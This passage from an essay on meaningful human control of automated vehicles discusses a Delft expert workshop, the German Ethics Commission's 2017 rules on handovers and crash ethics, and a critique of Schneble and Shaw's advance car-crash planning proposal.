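Interviews are limited as a test of this because drivers can describe a moment when the car frightened them, but not a hazard that neither they nor the car noticed. People who overtrust a system are also the least likely to report that they do. The interviewees, like those in Nordhoff's study of why drivers disengage Autopilot, were closer to enthusiasts than to typical owners, so an average driver may understand the system even less. A list of failures also does not show how often they occur.

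*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) reports a Delft workshop at which 11 experts from universities, applied research, industry and government agreed that drivers' control at Levels 2 and 3 is often not meaningful, because the task demands more than drivers can do and they misunderstand what the system can do. The experts also distinguished legal liability from real responsibility. If the law holds the driver responsible, a company may feel little pressure to fix the design, and the problem persists.

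The participants wanted cars that remain safe when the human fails as well as when a component does. They also proposed assessing drivers throughout their lives instead of once, and recertifying cars when a software update changes how they behave. An update can suddenly make a driver's accurate knowledge of a car wrong, so recertification would directly serve the tracing condition.

The workshop is weak evidence that experts in general hold these views, because the organisers invited the participants and opened with a talk on why meaningful human control matters before everyone agreed that it does. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* says Level 3 drivers must stay vigilant at all times, which is stricter than the engineering standard. The criticism therefore applies fully to Level 2, and to Level 3 only where a car gives too little warning.

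### Twenty rules from a German commission

Lawyers, philosophers and engineers can agree on ethical rules for automated driving. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a 14-member Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the country's constitutional court. Its members included engineers, philosophers, a theologian and representatives of motorists, consumers and the car industry. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017.

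The commission sided with the human-factors researchers on handovers. It said manufacturers should design highly automated cars so that they practically never need to hand control to the driver abruptly in an emergency. The system should adapt to the way people communicate, instead of requiring people to adapt to it.

The commission treated the power to override as a mark of who is responsible. It said people must be able to tell whether they are in a driverless system or one where the driver can overrule the machine and so remains accountable, and that the car should record who was in control. It did not give every passenger a right to take the wheel, but it considered a state requirement to use fully automated transport ethically questionable, because this could reduce a person to a component in a network.

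Under the rules, accountability moves from the motorist to the makers and operators of the technology and to the authorities that decide on infrastructure and law, and courts should reflect this shift. Britain went further in 2024 by making the user-in-charge immune from prosecution for how a self-driving car drives.

The commission could agree partly because it dealt in general principles. Its members did not have to decide how many seconds make a handover abrupt, or how much of the blame moves to the manufacturer when a driver ignores 23 warnings. The rules are not law, but they show that specialists from different fields can agree that a car should not abruptly hand control to the driver and that the driver should not take the blame for everything.

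The commission was stricter about crashes in which injury is unavoidable. Awad and colleagues quote its rule that "it is also prohibited to offset victims against one another" and that those who create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". The same rule allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries, so a car may sometimes choose the less harmful manoeuvre.

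### Stating crash preferences in advance

In *Advance Car-Crash Planning* (2021), Christophe Schneble and David Shaw, one of the Basel interviewers, proposed that a car's occupant might still have a say in such a crash without touching the controls. They took the idea from medicine, where patients can record in advance which treatments they would want if they became unable to speak for themselves.

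Shaw and Schneble argue that in an emergency, a human can't process the scene fast enough to decide, while a computer can process it but has no moral judgement. They therefore want the two to decide together. The person would explore their values with the car before any emergency, and the car would apply those values to what its sensors detect in the last second. In their view, this keeps a human in control of the decision and responsible for it.

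The plan avoids the problem of the startled driver, since nobody has to take over the controls. But the comparison with medicine fails at an important point, because a car owner who asks to be protected at all costs is deciding what happens to other people, whereas a patient who refuses a ventilator decides about their own body. In the boulder scenario from the Basel interviews, a car whose owner had put their own survival first would swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian who never knew about that preference or agreed to it. The German rule against sacrificing uninvolved people would forbid that choice.

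Shaw and Schneble's plan would work better if owners could choose only among options that put the risk on themselves. An owner could set the car to hit a boulder rather than endanger anyone on the pavement, although a passenger might object to being killed because of the owner's choice.

The plan could also make the owner a new kind of crumple zone. Someone who answered a few hypothetical questions when they bought the car might be held responsible for a death six years later, in a situation that none of the questions described. The car would have applied their answers using software they did not write and could not inspect. Under the tracing condition, the owner does not understand the system well enough to be solely responsible, so the company that turned their answers into a manoeuvre would have to share the responsibility.
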